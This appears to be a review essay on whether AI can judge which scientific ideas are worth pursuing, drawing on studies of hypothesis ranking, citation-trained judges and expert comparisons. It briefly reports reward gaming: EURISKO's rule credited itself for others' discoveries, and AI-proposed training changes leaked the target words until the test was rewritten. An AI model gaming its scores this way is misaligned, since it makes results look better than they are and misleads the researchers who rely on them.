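There is some evidence that untested ideas are accumulating. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined records of AI use with a survey of scientists. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) gives the survey's figures in an interview with Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study. Of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, 41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Respondents saved about seven hours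 a week by using AI, but nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

The study did not examine how good the untested hypotheses were. Codreanu told Gamble that he suspects many are worth considering, since scientists bothered to put them in a queue. He is optimistic that AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but finds it hard to say how a ranking should weigh these against each other.

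### How AI changes what is worth pursuing

AI can change all three inputs to the formula. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A predicted shape can make a hypothesis about the protein more plausible, and it can make the hypothesis more valuable by suggesting how a drug might attach to the protein. The largest effect may be on cost, because finding a shape by experiment can take months and predicting it can take seconds.

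Lower testing costs can change which hypotheses are worth testing, even if the hypotheses stay the same. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 30 and is considering 100 hypotheses, one with an expected value of 10 and 99 with an expected value of 6 each. If each test costs 3, the laboratory can run ten, and the best choice includes the most valuable hypothesis. If AI then reduces the cost of testing the other 99 to 0.3 each, the laboratory should drop the most valuable one. Testing the other 99 costs 29.7 and has a total expected value of 594, while testing the most valuable one leaves enough money for only 90 others, for a total of 550.

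This is a sensible decision for one laboratory in one year. If every laboratory makes it every year, nobody will ever test the best idea, and that resembles one of the dangers that Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call "illusions of pursuitworthiness". They distinguish three:

- **Spurious plausibility** makes an idea look more probable than it is. AlphaFold sometimes predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has none, which could send biologists looking for a mechanism that doesn't exist.
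- **Illusory fertility** makes an idea look more productive than it is. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues cite a study in which specialists in language processing carried out ideas from language models and from experts, and the models' ideas came out as less fruitful.
- **Efficiency traps** lead scientists to do what is quick and cheap at the expense of what they will need later. Some structural biologists worry that accurate predictions of protein shapes will draw effort away from understanding how proteins fold.

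Scientists had such illusions before AI, and particle physicists' hopes for supersymmetry may have been one. Whether AI makes them more common depends partly on whether a system gives users a way to judge how far to trust its output. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, and researchers can compare the scores with experiments. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, nobody has yet solved the problem of how to indicate confidence in more open-ended scientific reasoning.

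### Predictions that steer research

Khosrowi examines AI systems that help researchers choose questions, unlike AlphaFold, which biologists use to answer questions they have already chosen. Some learn from millions of papers which pairs of concepts researchers are likely to combine next, and others propose ideas directly. He raises four concerns about these systems.

Predictions about which concepts researchers will combine can influence what researchers do. Suppose a system lists 100 pairs of concepts, and researchers would have combined 30 of them within five years without seeing the list. The developers publish the list, researchers take ideas from it, and they combine 60. The system's accuracy has doubled, but the increase measures its influence on researchers and doesn't show that the extra 30 projects were worth doing. Tests on past papers avoid this problem because the predictions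 could not have affected those papers. But these tests show only that a system can predict what researchers would have done anyway.

Khosrowi distinguishes five effects that a system might have on research.

| Effect | Pursued without the system? | Pursued with it? | Worth pursuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Yes | Yes, sooner | Not specified |
| Expansion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misdirection | No | Yes | No |
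| Foreclosure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prevention | Yes | No | No |

Foreclosure is the hardest to detect because it leaves no failed project behind. Researchers could give a system to randomly chosen laboratories and compare them with the rest. The comparison would show what the system changed, but someone would still have to judge which changes were improvements.

Khosrowi also worries about what the systems learn to predict. Two concepts may be likely to appear together because the connection is promising, because a funder likes it, or because well-connected institutions happen to work on both. A system trained to predict the connection will use all these clues, so its developers make a mistake if they recommend the connection because it is likely. Some developers instead look for promising ideas that people would probably miss. Khosrowi replies that being neglected doesn't show that an idea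 is good either, and that both approaches need an independent standard of what is worth pursuing.

He also doubts that these systems can do much more than recombine familiar ideas, and fears that a few dominant systems could make research more uniform. There is less reason to doubt their originality now than when he wrote in March, because AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, though people had posed them. But even original systems could make research more uniform, since thousands of laboratories could all follow the same suggestion.

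Finally, deciding which diseases to study, or whether to study diseases or distant galaxies, involves moral and political values. People could set the goals and let the system work out how best to reach them. Khosrowi objects that researchers often discover their goals as they work, as when machine learning research revealed problems of bias that then became research topics themselves. This counts against setting the goals permanently, but people could revise them every few months, as funding bodies already do.

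All four concerns might apply to human committees too, but Khosrowi responds that automation spreads the same flaws much further. This is persuasive if most scientists use one or two systems, because a biased grant committee affects only its own applicants, who can usually apply elsewhere.

### Curiosity and surprise as computable aims

Krenn and Champion are more hopeful. They want to translate the motives of good scientists, such as curiosity, surprise and interest, into quantities that a computer can calculate and a machine can try to increase. Computer scientists already have two measures of surprise:

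surprisal = −log₂ P(result)

Bayesian surprise = sum over hypotheses of P(H | result) × log₂[P(H | result) ÷ P(H)]

Surprisal measures how improbable a result was, and Bayesian surprise measures how much it changes one's beliefs. If someone tosses a coin that is certainly fair 20 times, any particular sequence has a surprisal of 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero, because nobody learns anything about the coin. Now suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and an experiment gives a result that one of them made 90 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent. The surprisal is only 1 bit. The probabilities of the hypotheses move from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, so the Bayesian surprise is

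0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A machine that seeks improbable results can waste time on noise. Yuri Burda and colleagues found this with game-playing programs that earned curiosity rewards, as in the Super Mario example. A television showing random images in a maze slowed the programs' progress, because they could never learn to predict the next image. Bayesian surprise avoids this problem. A machine can also average Bayesian surprise over an experiment's possible results, and so choose the experiment it is likely to learn most from.

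But bits do not measure importance. Settling a question about dark matter and settling whether a particular coin is biased can both yield 0.53 bits. Krenn and Champion's own example of success, IBM's Chef Watson project, used a separate measure for usefulness. The researchers wanted a program to invent creative recipes. They measured novelty by Bayesian surprise and usefulness by how pleasant a dish should taste, which they estimated from data on flavours and people's ratings. The program maximised a combination of the two, and chefs judged many of the results both new and good. Nobody has comparable data for estimating the value of theories.

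Psychologists commonly describe something as interesting if it is new and complex but people feel they could understand it. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space, and found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive than the ones people had devised. After half a year of analysis, they still could not understand why the designs worked. A machine built to select interesting designs, in the psychologists' sense, might have passed over them.

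Krenn and Champion recognise that a machine may learn to raise its score without doing better science, and they would leave people to set the broad direction of research and divide resources. They therefore agree with Khosrowi about who should set the goals, but disagree more about whether it makes sense to build the measures before anyone has settled what those measures should track.

### Why everyone should not back the favourite

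Even if a machine could perfectly identify the most promising idea, a scientific community would do badly if all its members worked on that idea. In 1990 Philip Kitcher called this the problem of the division of cognitive labour.

Suppose ten laboratories are trying to solve a problem. Approach A has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one and approach B has a 20 per cent chance. If an approach is right, each laboratory using it has an even chance of finding the solution, independently of the others. With *n* laboratories on A and *m* on B,

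probability that someone succeeds = 0.7 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ᵐ)

| Laboratories on A | Laboratories on B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 79.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 87.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 87.2% |

A tenth laboratory working on hypothesis A adds almost nothing to the chance of a solution, because if A is right, the other nine would probably find it anyway. Peirce made the same point about the next dollar spent on research.

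Kitcher noticed that ambition can help spread laboratories across approaches. If the successful laboratories share the credit equally, each of ten laboratories on A can expect about 7 per cent of it, while a laboratory that moves to B alone can expect 10 per cent. One will therefore move. A second would expect only 7.5 per cent on B, slightly less than it would get by staying, so the other nine stay on A. A central adviser that knew what every laboratory was doing could recommend putting six on A and four on B. An adviser that told each laboratory separately which approach was more likely to be right would send all ten to A.

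Scientific communities can also abandon a good idea too early. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in human stomachs, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause most ulcers. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, who used this case as an example, found in computer simulations that a community can settle on the wrong answer more often when all its members see one another's results than when they share less.

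Nielsen remarked to Patel that science gets stuck where the familiar heuristics fail. This is another reason to keep rival programmes going, because people who use the same heuristics will get stuck in the same place. Kuhn also valued disagreement because it spreads the risk. But variety helps only if the alternatives are serious. If B had a 1 per cent chance of being right instead of 20, the best split would raise the chance of a solution by only about half a percentage point.

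Scientists already let AI influence their choices. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68 per cent of the scientists it studied had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The accompanying paper, by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. They often asked the model to propose what to investigate when exploring possible directions, but when working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or assess it. These academics had chosen to use ChatGPT, and their messages cannot show whether they ended up studying the same things.

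In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most respondents said AI was making research in their field broader and more ambitious, but nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. Google DeepMind describes a similar tension in AI systems, which tend towards safe, familiar hypotheses when tuned for caution and make more mistakes when tuned for originality.

The best direct evidence of narrowing is Qianyue Hao and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, which Khosrowi cites. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6 per cent narrower. Individual scientists can therefore gain from AI while science as a whole studies a narrower range of topics. Much of this research used specialised tools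 that predate chatbots and work best where data are already plentiful, so the 4.6 per cent figure may not apply to language models that suggest ideas. The figure also does not show which topics scientists neglected, or whether any of them deserved more work.

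## Ways to program or train taste into a machine

Programmers tried to write down scientific taste long before language models. In 1976 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematics. It started with just over a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules that Lenat had written. Some rules proposed new concepts, others awarded points for interestingness, and the program worked next on whatever had the most points. One rule was, roughly, to look at the cases where an interesting operation gives an extreme result. Applying this rule to the operation of listing a number's divisors, AM came to the numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

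After a while AM found little more of interest. Lenat concluded that rules suited to sets worked poorly for numbers, and that AM could not write new rules. His next program, EURISKO, could write new rules, and it scored each rule by its part in valuable discoveries. One new rule soon had nearly the highest score possible. Lenat found that it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

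In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown added that AM had depended heavily on its programming language, Lisp. The program stored mathematical concepts as short pieces of Lisp, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Some of AM's apparent taste therefore came from the notation, much as one would expect from Goodman's argument about "grue".

Recent systems mostly base their scores on citations, experimental results or a language model's ratings rather than handwritten points, but both of Lenat's problems have recurred.

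### Tournaments between hypotheses

In Google's Co-Scientist, a language model scores the hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and copies of Google's Gemini model with different instructions then propose hypotheses, criticise them and rewrite the better ones. The system decides which are better by holding a tournament with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess.

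Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. Two hypotheses meet, the model picks a winner, and the winner gains points from the loser. In the standard version of Elo,

expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400</sup>)

change in A's rating = *K* × (actual result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. A hypothesis rated 1400 has an expected result of 0.76 against one rated 1200. If *K* is 32, it gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing.

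Comparing hypotheses takes a lot of computation, so the system uses more of it on the top-ranked ones. It compares those through simulated debates of several turns, and lower-ranked ones through a single exchange. A rewritten hypothesis competes alongside the original instead of replacing it, so a good idea isn't lost if the revision is bad. The system also adds recurring criticisms to the instructions for the next round, without changing Gemini itself.

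Over 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose throughout the run. But the same model wrote and rated the hypotheses, and Gottweis and colleagues say the ratings are not ground truth. They also had experts rank four systems' answers to 11 goals without knowing which system had produced each answer. Co-Scientist did best, but its average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best, was only slightly better than the average of 2.5 across all four systems.

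Laboratory tests gave better evidence that the system produces usable ideas. Oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates for treating a type of leukaemia, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. But nobody tested low-ranked candidates for comparison, and the experts made the final selection, so the result is only weak evidence that the tournament ranks candidates well.

A tournament can organise a model's judgement, but it adds no new information about what works. Letting the model look things up can help more. The reviewing part of Co-Scientist gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

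### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues trained a model's judgement on scientists' citations, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. From 2.1 million papers posted online up to 2024, they paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own total. A pair with 100 and 80 citations would not qualify, because the lead is only 20 per cent of the larger total. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

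The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider gaps, in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. Language models often pick whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and gave credit only if both answers were right. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, rather than 50%.

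| Way of answering | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess independently each time | 25% |
| Pick a paper at random and stick to it | 50% |
| Always choose the paper shown first | 0% |

The smallest model in the study scored 5.3 per cent before training and 61.9 per cent afterwards. The first score seems too low to reflect bad taste alone, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to give the same answer whichever order the options were presented in.

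The larger models started well above these levels, so their gains are easier to interpret. The table shows results for the best judge, a model with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025, after the training data | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
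| Biology papers from another website | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Which paper got higher peer-review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to say which model is better. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science and worse in physics, where most of the training pairs came from. The study shows more clearly that citation training can bring a fairly small model up to the level of a leading one.

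The improvement on peer review suggests that the judge learned something broader than citation habits, but that test was easy. It used papers from the top and bottom tenths of the ratings at a machine learning conference, and only those on which reviewers were confident and largely agreed. The typical gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, so we can infer little from the 88.5 per cent about the borderline papers that reviewers argue over. A stricter test compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same subfield and the same three months. Training still helped, which makes it unlikely that the judge merely recognises the work of famous laboratories.

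### A generator that learns from the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge, with 4 billion adjustable numbers, to train a second model to propose ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up. It writes *G* versions, here eight, and the judge compares every version with every other. The reward for each is its share of wins:

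*r* = wins ÷ (*G* − 1)

A version that beats five of its seven rivals earns 5/7, or about 0.71. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, since every comparison has one winner. The reward therefore shows which of the eight is best, but not whether any of them is good.

After training, the 30-billion-parameter version of the generator beat the untrained version on 81.5 per cent of 200 starting papers, as judged by a majority vote of three other language models. To see how much the citation data contributed, Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that was never trained on citations.

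| Judge used to train the generator | Wins, papers from January to July 2025 | Wins, papers from August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |

If training had no effect, the generator would win about half the time. Training it with an untrained judge raised its win rate to 73 per cent, and training the judge on citations added another 8.5 points. Nearly three-quarters of the gain on the earlier papers therefore needed no citation training. The untrained judge may already have been fairly good at predicting what scientists cite, or a generator trained to score well with one language model may also score well with others. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

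It is also unclear what the 81.5 per cent measures. The three voting models had to choose which of two abstracts would get more citations if both appeared at the same time. On real papers, the three together were right 84.4 per cent of the time. But the abstracts of real papers report finished work. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has carried out the ideas in the generator's abstracts, and a generator can get more votes by making bigger claims.

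That omission matters because language models' ideas often look convincing but fail when researchers carry them out, according to Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) suggests training reward models on the results of past experiments instead.

### Learning from results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had begun to do this for AI research. They collected pairs of methods for the same goal from conference papers and recorded which had worked better on most benchmarks (standard tests). One pair, for example, might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a method published after the model's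 knowledge cutoff. Accuracy rose from about 52 to 77 per cent. Of 45 pairs in language processing, the system judged 29 correctly, while the majority view of five specialists was correct for 22.

Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one, so a model could score well on such data just by spotting which method was new. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was much the same whether the newer method had won or lost. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3 per cent when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5 per cent when it pointed to the wrong one, so the system seems to use some of these shortcuts without depending on them. It was right on 21 of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which is encouraging, though random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

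The models predicted worse when they had to give reasons. GPT-4.1 reached 77 per cent when Wen and colleagues trained it on outcomes alone, but only 48 per cent when they also trained it on its own written reasoning. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,619 of them. On the other 869, it scored 77.1 per cent with answers alone and 71.4 per cent with explanations, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. This looks like Polanyi's tacit knowledge in a machine. A more mundane explanation for GPT-4.1's drop is that a model close to guessing writes poor reasons, and training on them doesn't help.

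A model can also use past results without being trained on them. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 written records of earlier experiments and asked it to predict how much various changes would improve an AI system. They scored how well its predicted ranking of the changes matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Records from the same project raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other projects raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. Of 13 models tested on one project, the weakest did better with records than the strongest did without them.

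The records came from 2,653 experiments that used about 172,000 hours of processor time. Few other sciences have such records, because their experiments are slower and people rarely write up the failures in a standard form. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time on just 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models of the GPT-5.2 generation, with no special training for the task, got between 14 and 26 per cent right. They were right about equally often whether or not they had called a result predictable. This second failing may be the more serious for a laboratory deciding which experiments it can skip, because it needs to know which predictions to trust.

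### Experiments as the reward

The most direct method is to run each idea and use the result as the reward. Si and colleagues built a system that turns a language model's ideas for improving AI training into code and runs the experiments automatically. For one of the two tasks, the reward was the accuracy of the resulting AI system, or zero if the idea's code failed, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also reports this work.

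Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the ideas but not the best score. The model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, partly because an ambitious idea gets no reward if its code has a bug. More generally, ordinary training favours a high average over a high best score. Suppose one generator always produces ideas that score 55, while another produces 49 ideas that score 40 for every one that scores 75. Training would favour the first, which averages 55 against 40.7, but a scientist who can test fifty ideas and keep the best would choose the second.

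Si and colleagues did better with evolutionary search, which leaves the model unchanged. In each round the model proposed variations on ideas that had already beaten the starting method, and some new ones. On a task of training a model to solve mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the best result from students who did the same task in a Stanford course. On another task, the search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes.

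During early development, several of the proposed changes repeated EURISKO's trick by letting the network see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the test to prevent this. They could do so because they knew exactly what a fair result would look like, but nobody has an equally exact test for whether an explanation is good.

### What citations leave out

Citations exist for every field and cost almost nothing to collect, so they will probably remain the main alternative where experiments are slow. But they record attention, and scientists cite a paper not only because it is right but also because it supplies a handy tool, because everyone working on the topic cites it, or because they think it is wrong. In an example that Tong and colleagues print, the judge's reasoning includes "citation momentum" along with the topic and its practical relevance. Momentum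 is a sensible consideration for the question the judge was asked, but it would be a poor reason for a reviewer to think an idea is good.

A correct idea scores badly by this standard if everyone ignores it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists took almost no notice until 1900. A judge trained on citations in 1890 would have learned to rate papers like Mendel's as unimportant. It would also share the lag that McAllister describes in scientists' sense of beauty, because it learns from what has recently succeeded.

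Tong and colleagues' formal definition of impact avoids this problem because it adds up the citations a paper can expect over all future years. Mendel does very well on that definition. But the training labels can only be based on the citations papers have received so far. For the test on papers from 2025, Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, when the oldest papers had been out for less than nineteen months. The peer-review test has the same limitation, because reviewers' scores are also an early reaction.

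Tong and colleagues offer a philosophical defence, arguing that taste was never a private matter. They cite David Hume, who argued in 1757 that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant, who held that a person exercising taste considers how others might judge. They regard citations as such a joint verdict, which scientists reach by using and extending one another's work.

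Hume only partly supports using citations to train an AI judge of taste. His qualified judges were rare people with practice, wide experience and no prejudice, whereas a citation count includes everyone who publishes. His best evidence of merit was that readers still admired Homer after two thousand years, and the training labels cover a far shorter time. Kant also distinguished claiming that others *ought* to agree from predicting that they will, and the AI judge's training rewards only the prediction.

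The defence works better for some parts of taste than for others. If good judges admire a poem for centuries, that may be all it means for the poem to be good. But agreement among chemists did not make Dalton right that water contains one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom. Citations are therefore a weak guide to which explanation to accept. They are a more useful guide to what to pursue, because one reason to pursue an idea is that other people will be able to build on it, and a citation is often a sign that somebody has.

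### When the old heuristics stop working

Nielsen's objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that science gets stuck where the old heuristics fail, applies to any taste learned from the past, whether from citations or experiments. AM ran into the same difficulty when it moved from sets to numbers. Patel brought up Isaac Newton, who worked on alchemy and theology in the same 25 years as his mathematics. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in an essay that Newton's writings on these subjects were just as careful and methodical. The same habits of mind produced the theory of gravity but nothing lasting in alchemy.

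One reply is that scientists are too few to have used the old methods everywhere those methods would work. A machine with conventional taste could find a great deal in the places scientists have missed, though it would do no better than scientists on problems where everyone is stuck.

Another reply is that a system can learn when a familiar rule does not apply. Wang and colleagues describe a small example. A simple statistical method predicted a gain of 0.018 on a new project because changes involving a training technique called Muon had usually helped in similar past experiments. The change instead made things worse by 0.036. The project already used Muon, so the change meant something different there. The language model, with no records of past experiments, had predicted a loss of 0.035. This is a far smaller achievement than developing quantum mechanics, but it shows that a machine's judgement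 need not just repeat whatever worked last time.

Nielsen's own remedy is to have many people try different ideas. Machines could easily try many ideas, but getting them to try different ones may be harder, because in Si and colleagues' experiment, training made the model's ideas more alike.

### Judging an idea before its future

Tao objects that nobody can grade an idea in isolation, because how fruitful it proves depends on what people later do with it. He told Patel that engineers once considered base-three computers, which might have become standard instead of binary ones, and that today's language models might not use the transformer if another design had done the job first. If Tao is right, even a perfect reader of the original transformer paper could not have been sure how influential it would become.

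But a reader can make useful predictions without being sure, just as insurers set sensible prices without knowing who will have an accident. The judge scored 83 per cent on papers from 2025, which shows that a paper's reception is partly predictable over a year or so. The judge also draws on more than the paper itself, since a language model has learned a great deal about what scientists in each field currently want and use. And if an idea becomes fruitful partly because people adopt it, it is reasonable to train a model to predict adoption, as long as scientists are not adopting ideas because the judge recommended them.

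These replies are convincing for short periods, but Tao was talking about the test of time, and deep learning, which he also mentioned, was unpopular in AI research for many years. Developers could train a judge on what scientists had written and cited by 1990, show it papers that almost nobody had cited by then, and ask it which ones became important after 2000. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations change over time, which would be a start. The test would be hard to run because it needs a language model trained on nothing written since 1990. A current model's training data already includes evidence of which papers became famous.

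## How AI judgement of research compares with experts'

An AI judge trained on citations learns how scientists received finished papers, but a scientist deciding what to do next has to judge work that nobody has done yet. In 2025 and 2026, several teams compared AI systems with experts at judging work that had not yet been done. In one test the best model did clearly worse than the experts, and in another the best model did better. The teams called all of these abilities taste, but they gave the models different tasks and took their standards of good judgement from different sources.

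### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as what research would help when a system's defences pass every test but fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored all three proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

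Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as the overall rate afterwards was 49 per cent. Agreement rose clearly, to 68 per cent, only where a researcher still reported strong confidence after the discussion. It reached 83 per cent where that researcher's scores for the two proposals were also at least two points apart, though this was based on only about twenty comparisons.

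Baig and colleagues built their test from judgements like these. They kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 out of 166. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do, they checked how often the scores of other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first, favoured the same proposal. Agreement was 77 per cent, but that figure often combines scores from two people who had each seen only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

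The filter uses only the first researcher's confidence and scores, not whether anyone else agreed, so it does not create this agreement. But fewer than one in five of the comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence, and the test therefore measures agreement on 92 unusually clear pairs. A laboratory choosing between two decent proposals will more often face a pair that the filter would have excluded.

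The agreement rate also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 77 per cent requires *q* to be about 0.87, so a judge that was always right would match the labels about 87 per cent of the time. On the unfiltered judgements, agreement of 53 per cent requires *q* to be about 0.62, so a perfect judge would match the experts only about 62 per cent of the time and would be hard to tell from a poor one.

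The calculation assumes there is a right answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 37 per cent of cases the cause was fairly mundane, such as someone misreading the proposal or not knowing about earlier work. In another 23 per cent the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and an experiment might show who was right. But in 21 per cent they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. This is Kuhn's problem of weights again, and more information would not necessarily settle these disagreements.

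### Models as judges of proposals

Claude Fable 5 did best on these pairs, choosing the labelled proposal 60 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length and 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about ten points either way, so its best score was only narrowly better than chance, and nearly all the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models on practical tasks, scored near chance.

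Part of the gap comes from pairs of proposals that answered the same question. On these pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question better, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to concentrate on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points on average. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs, which is so far below chance that it suggests the model was applying a wrong rule. Developers might fix this fault without improving a model's judgement of research.

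The human judgements have weaknesses too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the labels might sometimes have been right. The test measures whether a model could stand in for these researchers when they feel sure, which would be useful, but not whether the research they preferred would have succeeded.

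Much of the evidence that AI systems have good ideas depends on other AI systems judging those ideas. Co-Scientist's tournament works this way, and so did the test in which Tong and colleagues' trained generator beat the untrained one. So it matters how well AI judges match experts in general.

The largest comparison is Bao, Wu and colleagues' *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026). In their survey, 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that AI models had proposed for the puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers. Three models then rated the same hypotheses. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The models rated nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores changed little.

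A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did much better. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel in 69 per cent of cases, and the one rated more probable in 67 per cent. The best general-purpose preference model scored 49 and 55 per cent. Bao and colleagues point out that two peer reviewers at a conference agree about which of two submissions is better only 61 per cent of the time, but those reviewers were comparing whole papers, which is a different task. The scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and more feasible, and a model trained on their ratings can learn this tendency along with their expertise.

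Judgements of novelty seem especially fragile. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected machine learning conference submissions whose originality reviewers had praised or disputed. They paired the praised submissions with disputed ones or with ideas from an older language model, and varied the instructions to six model judges. Telling a judge that reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. This instruction made one judge more accurate and another less accurate. Letting the judges see related papers or reason for longer helped little.

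Sternlicht and colleagues had assumed that the model's ideas were less novel than the praised human ones, so they asked a computer science professor to check 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which. In 25 of the pairs, their best judge of pairs had preferred the model's idea or could not decide. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30. One professor cannot settle which ideas are more novel, but the unstable verdicts are a problem even if the professor is wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be correct.

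*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions instead of full ideas. Model judges rated model-generated questions as more novel than those pursued in real papers, but experts preferred the questions from the papers. The scoring favoured the models, because it compared the best of five generated questions with a single human one. If all six were equally good and no scores were tied, the best of the five would win 5 times out of 6. But this does not explain the experts' preference. They found many of the generated questions too narrow, for example because they stayed close to a single earlier paper, and the model judges often missed this unless asked to score it.

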